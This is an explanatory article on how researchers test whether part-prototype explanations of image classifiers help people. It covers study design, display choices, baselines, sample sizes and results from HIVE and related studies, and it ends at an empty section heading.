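# Testing with people whether part-prototype explanations help them judge an image classifier's decisions

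## What a part-prototype explanation shows and what there is to test

Image classification means assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as a bird photograph to one of 200 species. The programs that do this well are neural networks, which contain millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels on a large set of example pictures. The trained network is often accurate but almost always hard to inspect, because nobody can tell from the numbers why it classified a particular photograph as a cardinal.

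A part-prototype network is an image classifier whose last stage is easier to understand than usual. It stores patches of its training images, called part-prototypes or prototypes, and compares them with regions of each new image. It then classifies the image by adding up the matches or branching on them. The matches also serve as the explanation, for example that the bird is probably a cardinal because this part of the photograph looks like that patch of a known cardinal.

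Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built the first such network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*, and presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019. They tested it on car models and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs that most later studies also use. CUB has 11,788 images of 200 species, with the positions of 15 body parts marked. Wah, Branson and colleagues noted in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that some pairs of species, including many of the sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert bird watchers.

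### How ProtoPNet gets from patches to a class

ProtoPNet first passes the photograph through an ordinary convolutional network, a kind of neural network that scans an image with small filters. The network turns a bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, that describes the corresponding region of the image. A prototype is a list of the same length, so ProtoPNet compares it with a region by measuring the distance between the two lists.

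Write $p_j$ for prototype number $j$ and $z$ for the list in one cell of the grid. ProtoPNet takes the squared distance between them, turns it into a similarity, and keeps the highest value found anywhere in the image:

$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity score is $s_j$, and the cell that produced it gives the matched region. A large distance gives a score near 0, a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.69, and the score rises steeply as the distance approaches 0. The maximum depends on $\varepsilon$, so the score has no scale that an outsider would know. In the best-known example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a stored head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing. A reader can learn little from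 these scores beyond the fact that the head matched better.

Because the model takes the maximum similarity score, every prototype has a matched region in every image, even when nothing in the image resembles it. The low score is the only sign that such a match is poor.

The network then computes a total for each class by multiplying every similarity score by a weight and adding the results. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for all the others. The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it is not that one". A standard function, the softmax, converts the totals into probabilities.

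During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any picture. ProtoPNet therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest list of numbers from a training image of the same class, so that the explanation can show a patch of that image. Chen and colleagues set the patch's edges by drawing the smallest rectangle around the pixels in the top 5 percent of the prototype's similarity map.

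This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose there are two classes, cardinal and scarlet tanager, and three prototypes. Both birds are red, but only the cardinal has a crest and only the tanager has black wings. The new photograph shows a tanager and has four regions. The middle columns give squared distances, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001.

| Prototype and its class | Head | Breast | Wing | Branch | Matched region | Similarity score |
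|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crest (cardinal) | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | Head | 1.61 |
| Red breast (cardinal) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 2.40 | Breast | 3.04 |
| Black wing (tanager) | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | Wing | 2.40 |

With weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 otherwise, cardinal gets 1.61 + 3.04 = 4.65 and tanager gets 2.40. The softmax turns that gap into a probability of about 90 percent for cardinal. The network is confident and wrong: the tanager's breast really is red, and its head lay close enough to the stored crest to add a little more. (The example is unfair to the tanager, which has only one prototype. A real ProtoPNet gives every class the same number.)

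That number is usually ten, which makes 2,000 prototypes for CUB. Ten is more a convention than a finding. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer asked how Chen and colleagues had chosen it, and remarked that humans probably look at fewer regions. *Diverse by Design* (2026) still uses ten per class on CUB. The formula has varied more. According to *This Looks Like Those* (2023), some later networks replace the distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists.

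### Trees and heatmaps

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) puts the prototypes into a decision tree, ProtoTree. Each fork tests for one prototype anywhere in the image, and the image goes left or right depending on whether it is present, until it reaches a class. For example, a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye is classified as a scarlet tanager. In training the image goes down both sides of every fork, weighted by similarity, but Nauta and colleagues found that they could afterwards switch to yes-or-no forks without losing accuracy. On CUB the pruned tree has roughly 200 prototypes and takes about 8 decisions per image. Unlike ProtoPNet, it routinely uses the absence of a prototype as evidence.

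The main alternative to prototypes is the heatmap, or saliency map, which is laid over the image to mark the pixels or regions said to matter for a prediction. Two kinds recur in the experiments with people. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for networks that are already trained. Its heatmap coarsely marks the regions with features that raise the score of a chosen class. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) presents BagNet, a network that scores every small patch separately and averages the results, so its heatmap shows how much evidence for a class each patch contributed. Both kinds of heatmap mark a location but don't show what the marked region resembles, which a prototype is supposed to add.

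### The claim, and the four links in it

Chen and colleagues called ProtoPNet interpretable because it has "a transparent reasoning process when making predictions". They compared that process to how ornithologists and physicians explain a difficult identification, by pointing to a part and naming the known case it looks like. Nauta and colleagues made a stronger claim for ProtoTree, arguing that the tree is small enough to print out and that a person can work through it and arrive at the model's answer.

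*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives the usual case for ProtoPNet as three reasons: the last step is a simple weighted sum, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. An engineer can confirm the first two by reading the code. Whether the parts are meaningful depends on the people who look at them, and Chen and colleagues supported this claim with well-chosen examples. One NeurIPS reviewer found the interpretation results "a bit weak" because the comparison with other methods rested on a single picture, but accepted the authors' reply. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) and *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) reported the first large tests with participants.

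If a prototype explanation is to help someone judge a classifier's decision, four things have to hold:

1. The person recognises the prototype, that is, can say which feature the patch shows.
2. The person sees the resemblance between the prototype and its matched region.
3. The person can predict the model's output from the matches.
4. The person can tell whether that output is right.

It would be convenient if these stood or fell together, because then one experiment would do. They don't.

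A person can recognise what a prototype shows without seeing how it resembles the patch the network matched it to. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense to people only if two patches look similar to the network exactly when they look similar to a human. They then showed that this condition can fail in both directions. In one experiment, they took bird photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for a person to notice. Before the change, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the head in the photograph. Afterwards, it matched the same prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score, and still named the right species. A person shown that match could recognise the prototype as a head but would not see its resemblance to the stomach.

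In the other experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on CUB after compressing the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files. When they gave the trained network the uncompressed version of a test photograph, the similarity score of its best-matching prototype fell sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, which the display did not show. A participant could pass tests of recognition and resemblance here and still be wrong about why the score was high. Elhadri and colleagues likewise object that, with ordinary images, a match does not show whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

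These experiments show that the similarity the network computes can differ from the similarity a person sees. They do not show how often this happens with unaltered photographs, which only participants' judgements can establish.

People can also see a resemblance between a prototype and an image patch when neither shows any part of the bird. In a ProtoPNet explanation shown in *Diverse by Design*, five of the prototypes show background and two show a wing. A participant who says that two patches of foliage look alike may be right, but has learned nothing about the bird. Even with a good result on resemblance, researchers still have to ask what the prototypes show. The study in *DisParQ* (2026) treated such questions separately, with each of its 120 participants answering 21 questions about whether a prototype stands for a consistent part and 21 about where in an image the model would locate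 it.

The classifier's output depends on each class's total score, and people can learn little about those totals from visual resemblance. In the invented example, a participant might agree that the breast and the wing both match well and still not know which class wins, because that depends on the scores, the weights and how many prototypes each class has. With 2,000 prototypes, a display can show only a fraction of the scores that make up the totals. But someone who sees the three scores with their class names can add them up and answer "cardinal" without looking at the pictures. High accuracy at predicting the output may therefore mean that people followed the visual comparison, or only that they added the scores.

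The gap that matters most in practice is between predicting the network's output and judging whether it is correct. A participant can understand the network well enough to predict that it will call a tanager a "cardinal" and still not know that the answer is wrong. A visible flaw in the explanation, such as a "crest" match on a head that has no crest, would help only if such flaws were more common when the network is wrong than when it is right.

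Evidence from outside image classification suggests that seeing how a model works can help people predict its output without helping them catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Only some participants saw the model's inner workings, but the model's predictions were the same for both groups. People who saw a clear model with only two inputs were best at predicting its output. Yet in the first experiment, those who saw the workings were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced an unusual apartment, one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The likely cause was too much information, since the difference nearly disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual apartments. A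 price formula is very different from a set of bird patches, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the risk that too much information will keep people from noticing mistakes still applies, particularly with a display as crowded as ProtoPNet's.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing prototypes, because one of its two explanations consisted of similar example images. Participants who had to predict a simulated AI's answer about the fat content of meals preferred the examples to a list of recognised ingredients, and trusted them more. Participants who had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice, preferred the list, even though they caught the AI's errors better with the examples. A designer who ran only the prediction task would therefore have misjudged which explanation people prefer when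 making decisions, and choosing by that preference would have meant picking the explanation with which people missed more errors.

A correct verdict at the end also doesn't prove that the earlier links held. A bird watcher would reject a wrong "cardinal" label from the photograph alone. A participant who ignores the explanations and always answers "correct" can also appear competent. The single ProtoPNets that Chen and colleagues tested on cropped CUB images were right between 76 and 80 percent of the time, so on a random sample of their predictions, this participant would get the same score.

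## Preparing the display, the participants and the comparison

In HIVE, their 2022 test framework, Kim and colleagues chose which predictions to show so that participants would gain no advantage by always answering "correct". In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether the prediction was correct. Five of the ten predictions were wrong, so anyone who answered "correct" every time would score 50 percent. In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct class, so guessing would score 25 percent.

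Researchers make many more such choices before the first participant arrives. In the other founding study, from 2023, Davoodi and colleagues often made the opposite choice from Kim and colleagues, and explained why.

### What to leave out of the display

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each testing one explanation method on one task with 50 people. ProtoPNet was among the hardest methods to present because its full explanation of a single prediction has ten prototypes with their source photographs, plus heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues kept little more than the prototypes and their matched regions.

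The *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* explains the researchers' choices for the display. They removed the scores, the weights and the activation maps (heatmaps of the similarity across the image) to find out what people themselves consider similar. They shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet lists from best match to worst, to keep the order from influencing the ratings. They showed one class in the agreement task and four in the distinction task, because they thought it unrealistic to ask anyone to review all 200 classes. They also hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about birds.

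The ProtoTree model had 511 forks and took up to ten decisions per image, which overwhelmed people in the pilot studies. In the distinction task, participants therefore followed the model's path to the last two forks and made only those two decisions themselves, which led to one of four classes. ProtoTree had classified every photograph in this task correctly, so its path to those forks was always right, and the task can't show whether people would notice a wrong turn earlier in the tree. A second version of the agreement task came closer to testing this, because participants had to identify the first step they disagreed with.

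Davoodi and colleagues tested six part-prototype networks and ACE, which extracts recurring image regions but does not classify images. They used images of birds and cars, and a small set of images of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. When they asked participants to predict the model's output, they showed much of the information that Kim and colleagues had removed. Participants saw the ten strongest matches from any class, in order, each with a class number and a score given as a percentage of the strongest match's score.

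The table sets the main objections of Davoodi and colleagues beside the choices they criticised.

| Choice in HIVE | Reason for it | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles around the patches | The original methods draw them | They can take in areas that the network did not respond to |
| No scores, and prototypes grouped by class | People should judge similarity themselves, and cannot review 200 classes | The network does not decide this way |
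| Four-point rating scales | They allow a comparison between people's judgements and the model's | People mean different things by the same point on a scale |
| The true species as the standard | The test is about catching the model's errors | Participants may not know 200 species |
| Two part-prototype networks, one dataset | The aim was to compare different kinds of explanation | The scale is too small |

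Rectangles can mislead participants about which part of an image the network responded to. If the pixels that ProtoPNet has to enclose form two clumps, one in the sky at the top left and one in the grass at the bottom right, the rectangle covers the whole photograph, and a participant will reasonably conclude that the patch shows a bird. Davoodi and colleagues found rectangles that included the subject when the network had responded to the background, so they outlined the area with activation above 70 percent instead.

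Their threshold is also a choice, since a lower one would enclose more. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026), which generates prototype images instead of cutting patches from photographs, sets the threshold at 80 percent and draws a box around only the largest connected area. This avoids the misleading rectangle, but the participant never learns about the second clump.

Scores should be shown when testing whether people can predict the network's output and hidden when testing whether they see the resemblance between prototype and image, so each side is right about one task. In the invented example, the network mistook a tanager for a cardinal. HIVE's agreement task would show participants the two cardinal prototypes, the crest and the red breast, but not the black wing, which is the best evidence against the prediction. The display of Davoodi and colleagues would list the red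 breast (class 1, 100 percent), the black wing (class 2, 79 percent) and the crest (class 1, 53 percent). That is closer to how the network decides, but it also lets participants answer by adding up scores, and participants were told that the AI goes by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

Relative scores also hide how good the best match is, because it always shows as 100 percent. If all three similarity scores for the tanager were a tenth as high, the display would look the same, although the network's probability for "cardinal" would fall from about 90 percent to about 56. This matters much more to someone who has to decide whether to believe the model's answer than to someone who only has to name it.

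The complaint about rating scales applies to only part of HIVE. The similarity ratings are noisy because one person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "similar". But in the distinction task, which Kim and colleagues treat as their main test, participants choose among classes instead of using a scale. Davoodi and colleagues had participants choose the better of two prototypes, or the better of two matches. These choices only rank the options, and even the preferred one may be bad, so they repeated both experiments with the added options "Both" and "None".

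It seems less of a problem that participants don't know the species. Kim and colleagues chose birds partly for that reason, to find out whether an explanation can make up for the missing knowledge. Still, a low score doesn't prove that the prototypes are poor, because a layperson may be unable to tell two sparrows apart even when shown a clear patch of wing.

Davoodi and colleagues are right that HIVE covers few networks and datasets. Their objection that it assumes people can understand each piece of an explanation is also fair, since HIVE has no task in which participants say what a prototype shows.

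### Whether ten prototypes can stand for the model

Davoodi and colleagues checked how much it matters that a display shows only a few of a model's prototypes. For each bird photograph in the test set, they kept only the $k$ prototypes with the highest activation and let the network classify the image again. Write $S_k(x)$ for the prototypes kept for image $x$, $s_j(x)$ for the similarity score of prototype $j$, and $w_{cj}$ for its weight for class $c$. In a network that adds up its matches, the reduced model chooses

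$$\hat{c}_k(x)=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{j\in S_k(x)} w_{cj}\,s_j(x)$$

The check counts how often this class matches the full model's choice, whether or not that choice was right. Davoodi and colleagues repeated the check for values of $k$ from 1 to 100.

Suppose a display shows only the ten strongest prototype matches, which add up to 14 for cardinal and 12 for tanager. Thirty weaker matches, which the display leaves out, add 0.1 each to tanager. The full model predicts "tanager" by 15 to 14, but a careful reader of the display will answer "cardinal".

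ProtoPNet passed the check for most of its predictions. In ProtoPool, a network whose classes share 202 prototypes, only 12 percent of decisions stayed the same when just ten prototypes were kept, and only 39 percent did when 100 were kept. A list of the ten strongest matches therefore can't faithfully explain most of ProtoPool's decisions.

Davoodi and colleagues showed participants only the images for which the model's decision stayed the same after the cut to ten. This is fair to the participants, since nobody can predict a decision from a display that points to a different one. But the score then covers only those images. Even if people had predicted every ProtoPool decision that stayed the same, they would have predicted only about 12 percent of the model's decisions on bird photographs. A study that filters its images this way should report the share of images it kept alongside the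 share of decisions that people predicted.

HIVE's ProtoPNet display leaves out 199 of the 200 classes, or 196 in the distinction task. If each prototype counts only towards its own class, participants see everything that went into the total for each class they are shown, but nothing about the totals for the other classes. Kim and colleagues also pruned 331 of the 2,000 prototypes before the study, so participants judged the pruned model, which was right 79.9 percent of the time.

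### Finding people who look at the pictures

Both founding studies recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for pay. Kim and colleagues admitted workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98 percent, and paid them $12 an hour. On average, these participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between "have heard about" and "know the basics". A ProtoPNet study took them 13.6 minutes, about twice as long as a heatmap study, even though the ProtoPNet distinction task had four photographs instead of ten.

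Davoodi and colleagues screened participants on the task itself. In the experiments on prototypes and matches, workers first had to answer all seven practice items correctly. After that, two of every ten items were validation items, hand-picked by the researchers to catch careless answers. In the prediction experiment, participants also read that they would earn a reward only if they did clearly better than guessing.

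Such checks matter because inattentive participants can make an explanation look worse than it is. If attentive people would score 60 percent on a four-way choice, but one participant in five clicks at random, the average falls to 53 percent. However, checks that use hand-picked items may also select people who share the researchers' taste. This does no harm when the question has a definite answer, such as which class the model chose. But when the question is which of two patches is more interpretable, it removes some of the disagreement that the study ought to measure.

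Nobody can repeat either study on the same platform, because Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). The code that Kim and colleagues released still includes the web pages for each task, but a new study will need different scripts to launch the tasks and collect the answers. One likely alternative is Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports a study that recruited people there at $15 an hour and asked them to remove prototypes that focused on misleading patches.

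Moving from Mechanical Turk to Prolific may improve the data, because Mechanical Turk had a serious problem with machine-written answers. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in the summer of 2025, with a screening rule close to HIVE's. They flagged people who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested it. With about 50 people in each group, they flagged 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk and 8 percent on Prolific. HIVE doesn't have this problem, because Kim and colleagues finished it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

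Estimates for other platforms vary. The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They compared 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers with the workers' ChatGPT histories, and found that ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions. They may have missed some AI-assisted submissions, because many of these workers also used other chatbots.

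Another worry is software that completes the whole survey by itself. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) detected it in 11 to 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent elsewhere. Prolific funded the study, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not given them access to its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures, with 6 to 41 percent of participants failing its tests on seven platforms, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Until someone reconciles these numbers, researchers would do well to run a detection test on their own sample instead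 of trusting a platform's reputation.

Prototype studies ask mainly for clicks, but this gives only limited protection against AI-assisted answers. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 52.6 percent involved choices, ratings or exact answers, while Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. Validation items may not help much either, since Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that AI agents now pass nearly all conventional quality checks. A script that clicks at random pulls scores towards chance, but a capable chatbot may raise them, in which case the study measures how well the chatbot reads the display.

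Asking people not to use AI is an easy precaution. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they flagged none of the 50 participants, but they flagged only four in the ordinary version, so the difference could be luck. Comprehension questions also remain useful. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot answered 67.4 percent of them correctly, compared with 90.9 percent for everyone else, perhaps because they used the chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

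### What to compare the scores with

Kim and colleagues compared participants' scores with chance. They argued that a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging the model's decisions, because the display hid the class names. Someone in that group would see a photograph of a bird and learn only that a model had assigned it to some class.

For accuracy, the argument holds. Suppose this group accepts a share $a$ of all predictions. Its members can't tell right predictions from wrong ones, so they accept the same share of each. They score $a$ on the right predictions and $1-a$ on the wrong ones, and with equal numbers of both, the average is

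$$\frac{a+(1-a)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

whatever $a$ may be. Chance is therefore a fair baseline for the question of whether an explanation helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Fifty percent is not a baseline for trust, because $a$, the share of predictions that people would accept without explanations, can take any value. HIVE's participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, and Kim and colleagues concluded that explanations engender trust. But the prototypes made people more trusting if they would have accepted 40 percent of those predictions without explanations, and more sceptical if they would have accepted 70 percent. That share could easily be high, because the model was right about 80 percent of the time on ordinary test photographs, and a person who expects a computer to be that good will accept most of its answers without an explanation. A group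 shown no explanations, which Kim and colleagues considered uninformative, would have measured this share.

A study of overtrust, which means accepting a model's wrong predictions as right, needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. If the researcher assigns people to groups at random and shows everyone the class names, prior knowledge helps both groups equally, and the difference between them is the effect of the explanation. However, people who know the birds may answer from the photograph in either group, which would leave little difference between the groups. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this kind of comparison for a simulated racing car, showing typical driving situations as an explanation to 25 people and no explanation to another 25.

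A researcher who wants to keep the names hidden can show the second group whole photographs of the predicted class. HIVE's ProtoPNet display included the photographs that the prototypes came from, so participants could have compared whole birds and ignored the patches. Comparing them with a group that sees the same photographs with no patches marked would show what the patches add.

Random prototypes serve as a placebo. Participants see the real prediction with patches that had nothing to do with it. If they accept it just as often as they do with the real prototypes, they are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content. Patches from similar species make a fairer placebo, because a duck's bill next to a sparrow looks absurd and people may reject the prediction for that reason alone.

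### How many people and how many photographs

A second group makes the study considerably larger. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of scores between participants and $\delta$ is the difference that the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 belongs to a test at the 5 percent level. The 0.84 belongs to 80 percent power, which means that if a difference of size $\delta$ exists, the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

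A standard deviation of 30 percentage points is realistic, since HIVE reports 30.3 points for ProtoPNet in the distinction task. The study then needs about 141 people per group to detect a difference of 10 points. It needs about 565 per group to detect a difference of 5 points, because halving the difference quadruples the number. At HIVE's rate of pay and 13.6 minutes per person, two groups cost about $770 for the 10-point difference and $3,070 for the 5-point difference, before any platform fees.

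HIVE's 50 people per study would be too few for most such comparisons. Two groups of 50 have 80 percent power only for differences of about 17 points or more, and two groups of 25 only for differences of about 24 or more. Kim and colleagues list the small samples as a limitation. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a study with 18 participants per dataset, chosen "to ensure statistically significant results". No sample size can ensure significance, which also depends on how large the difference turns out to be. With a spread of 30 points, 18 people are enough to detect a gap of about 20 points from a fixed value.

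Showing each participant more photographs can partly make up for having fewer participants. In the ProtoPNet distinction task, each participant judged four photographs and so could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. If the four answers are independent, luck accounts for more than half of the variance in scores that Kim and colleagues observed. With 20 photographs per person, the spread of scores would shrink to about 22 points, and detecting a 10-point difference would take about 79 people per group instead of 141. But the session might then last an hour, and tired participants may stop looking closely.

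Some photographs are harder than others. Kim and colleagues divided each study into ten sets of photographs and gave each set to five people. If a set is hard, all five do badly, so the 50 people's scores give less information than 50 independent scores would. Suppose the scores of people who saw the same set have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(5-1)\times 0.1=1.4$, which leaves the equivalent of about 36 independent participants. Adding participants to the same ten sets makes the result more certain for those photographs, but not for others. It is better to add new sets, and to show the same sets to both groups so that a hard photograph lowers both averages.

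## Asking people what a prototype shows

Coherence, the degree to which a prototype shows one feature that people can recognise, is the easiest of the four links to test because participants can judge a prototype without seeing a new photograph or a prediction. Researchers have asked people to choose the better of two prototypes, accept or reject each one, rate it on a scale, or guess the class from a set of prototypes. The results depend heavily on the question. For example, ProtoTree's prototypes came second of seven in one study and last of three on bird photographs in another.

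### Choosing the better patch, or accepting both

Davoodi and colleagues showed participants two prototypes from different models trained on the same set of images and asked which was more interpretable. Participants made 1,104 of these forced choices. In another 1,304 comparisons, with new pairs of images, they could also answer "Both" or "None". The table shows how often they chose each model's prototype, with "Both" counting as a choice of each.

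| Model | What distinguishes it | Forced choice | With "Both" and "None" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | Training pushes a class's prototypes to differ from one another | 73% | 95% |
| ProtoTree | Prototypes sit at the forks of a decision tree | 64% | 90% |
| ProtoPNet | The original design | 52% | 66% |
| ProtoPool | Classes share prototypes | 47% | 61% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | A prototype consists of small pieces that can shift | 38% | 60% |
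| ACE | Extracts recurring image regions but does not classify | 38% | 53% |
| SPARROW | Training aims at distinct prototypes with a narrow meaning | 39% | 52% |

Forced choices only rank the models, because the win rates average about 50 percent whether all the prototypes are excellent or all are useless. A model's win rate also depends on which models it is compared with. ProtoPNet won 69 percent of its comparisons with Deformable ProtoPNet but only 30 percent of those with TesNet. Its overall win rate of 52 percent would have been much lower against stronger models.

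When participants could also answer "Both" or "None", the average rose to 68 percent, which gives some indication of quality. The top four models kept their order, but the extra options separated Deformable ProtoPNet from SPARROW, which had been almost level. The figures still varied with the pairing. Participants accepted 37 percent of Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes when they appeared beside ACE's and 75 percent when they appeared beside SPARROW's. The neighbouring image may have influenced participants, or the images in one set may have been worse. Davoodi and colleagues kept the pairs so that they could compare the two rankings. A researcher who only wants to know whether one model's prototypes are acceptable could show them one at a time.

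The instructions also limit what TesNet's 95 percent means. A good patch had to contain relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. Participants were asked to imagine someone pointing to the patch as the reason why the picture shows a bird, a car or a lion. A clear patch of a sparrow's head meets this standard even if it doesn't help tell one sparrow from another. The score therefore shows that TesNet's patches nearly always mark a recognisable part of the subject. It doesn't show that participants knew what the prototype stands for, since they didn't have to name the feature.

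SPARROW came last even though its designers wanted semantically coherent prototypes, which is a reason not to judge prototypes by what a model's designers intended. Davoodi and colleagues attribute SPARROW's result to a part of the training that draws prototypes towards frequently repeated patches, which are often background. They think Deformable ProtoPNet did poorly because its patches are too small to show much. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

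### Guessing the class from the prototypes

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) showed 15 people a set of prototypes and asked which of ten classes it belonged to. The classes were everyday things such as airliners, toasters and snowmobiles, so nobody needed expert knowledge. Participants chose the right class 98 percent of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55 percent of the time with ProtoTree's. Random guessing would give 10 percent.

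Participants then saw each prototype with its class name and answered yes or no to whether it was useful for identifying the class. Everyone said yes for only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's.

This sounds much worse than it may be, because unanimity is a harsh standard. If each of 15 people independently has a 90 percent chance of saying yes to a prototype, the chance that all of them do is

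$$0.9^{15}\approx 0.21$$

A model would therefore score about the same as ProtoTree if each of its prototypes convinced nine in ten people. The average share of yes answers would be a fairer summary.

The 27 percent is also compatible with the 98 percent, because a single prototype can be enough to identify a class. Suppose that 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes reveal their class, that the rest reveal nothing, and that the revealing ones are scattered at random. A set of ten then contains at least one revealing prototype with probability $1-0.73^{10}\approx 0.96$. The prototypes for the snowmobile class are consistent with this explanation, since two show the whole vehicle and three show background. A high score in the guessing game is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical prototype reveals.

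Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also asked participants whether the prototype was redundant. Participants often answered "no" for irrelevant prototypes, so the researchers could not tell from a "no" whether a prototype was distinctive or meaningless. A third option, such as "I can't tell what this shows", would have avoided the problem.

ProtoTree did well in Davoodi and colleagues' study but badly in the guessing game, apparently mainly because participants were asked different questions. Davoodi's participants judged each patch separately. In the guessing game, people had to infer a class from the prototypes along a path through the tree, and many classes share the early forks on that path. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues remark that the path for the snowmobile suggests an airplane until the last prototype, which shows snow. A tree can also reach a class by ruling out the others, and people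 can't guess a class from pictures of features it lacks.

The choice of images probably made the difference larger. A prototype from the wrong bird species still shows part of a bird, and Davoodi's participants could accept it, but in a tree trained on 30 unrelated classes, a prototype from the wrong class may show part of a different kind of object. The two studies also used different underlying networks and marked the patches differently, so the question and the images may not explain the whole difference.

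Two reasonable tests can give very different results for the same patch. The snow patch was the best clue in the guessing game, but under Davoodi's instructions participants should have rejected it as background.

### Rating a prototype on a scale

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) introduced ProtoPool in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*. To test its prototypes, they asked 40 Mechanical Turk workers to rate how salient the feature "pointed out by the AI system" was, from 1 (least) to 5 (most). Each question showed a training image beside a copy overlaid with a heatmap. Each worker answered 60 questions, for a total of 2,400 answers.

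Its main purpose was to test focal similarity, ProtoPool's new way of scoring matches. ProtoPool takes the maximum similarity, as ProtoPNet does, but subtracts the average similarity across the image, so a prototype scores highly only if it matches one small area much better than the rest. ProtoPool's average rating was 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without it, while ProtoTree's was 2.87.

The averages hide a large difference between datasets. The published counts of answers work out as follows:

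| Model | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| ProtoPool without focal similarity | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| ProtoTree | 2.50 | 3.23 |

On birds, 143 of the 400 ratings for ProtoTree were the lowest possible, but on cars it came close to ProtoPool. Someone who tested it only on birds would have concluded that its prototypes were poor in general.

These ratings also reverse the order in Davoodi and colleagues' study, where participants accepted ProtoTree's prototypes far more often than ProtoPool's. The wording of the questions probably matters here too. A salient feature is one that stands out, and a heatmap with one small bright spot stands out more than one that spreads over half the picture. ProtoPool's focal similarity is designed to produce small bright spots, so the question suited it. Davoodi's participants looked for an identifying part of the subject with nothing else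 around it, and Davoodi and colleagues considered ProtoPool's prototypes too broad.

As with forced choices, nobody knows what average rating would be good enough. The average of 3.66 is informative only when compared with the 2.85 for the same model without focal similarity. The 2,400 answers also cover only 180 images, 30 for each combination of model and dataset, so the averages may not hold for other prototypes.

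### Showing ten patches instead of one

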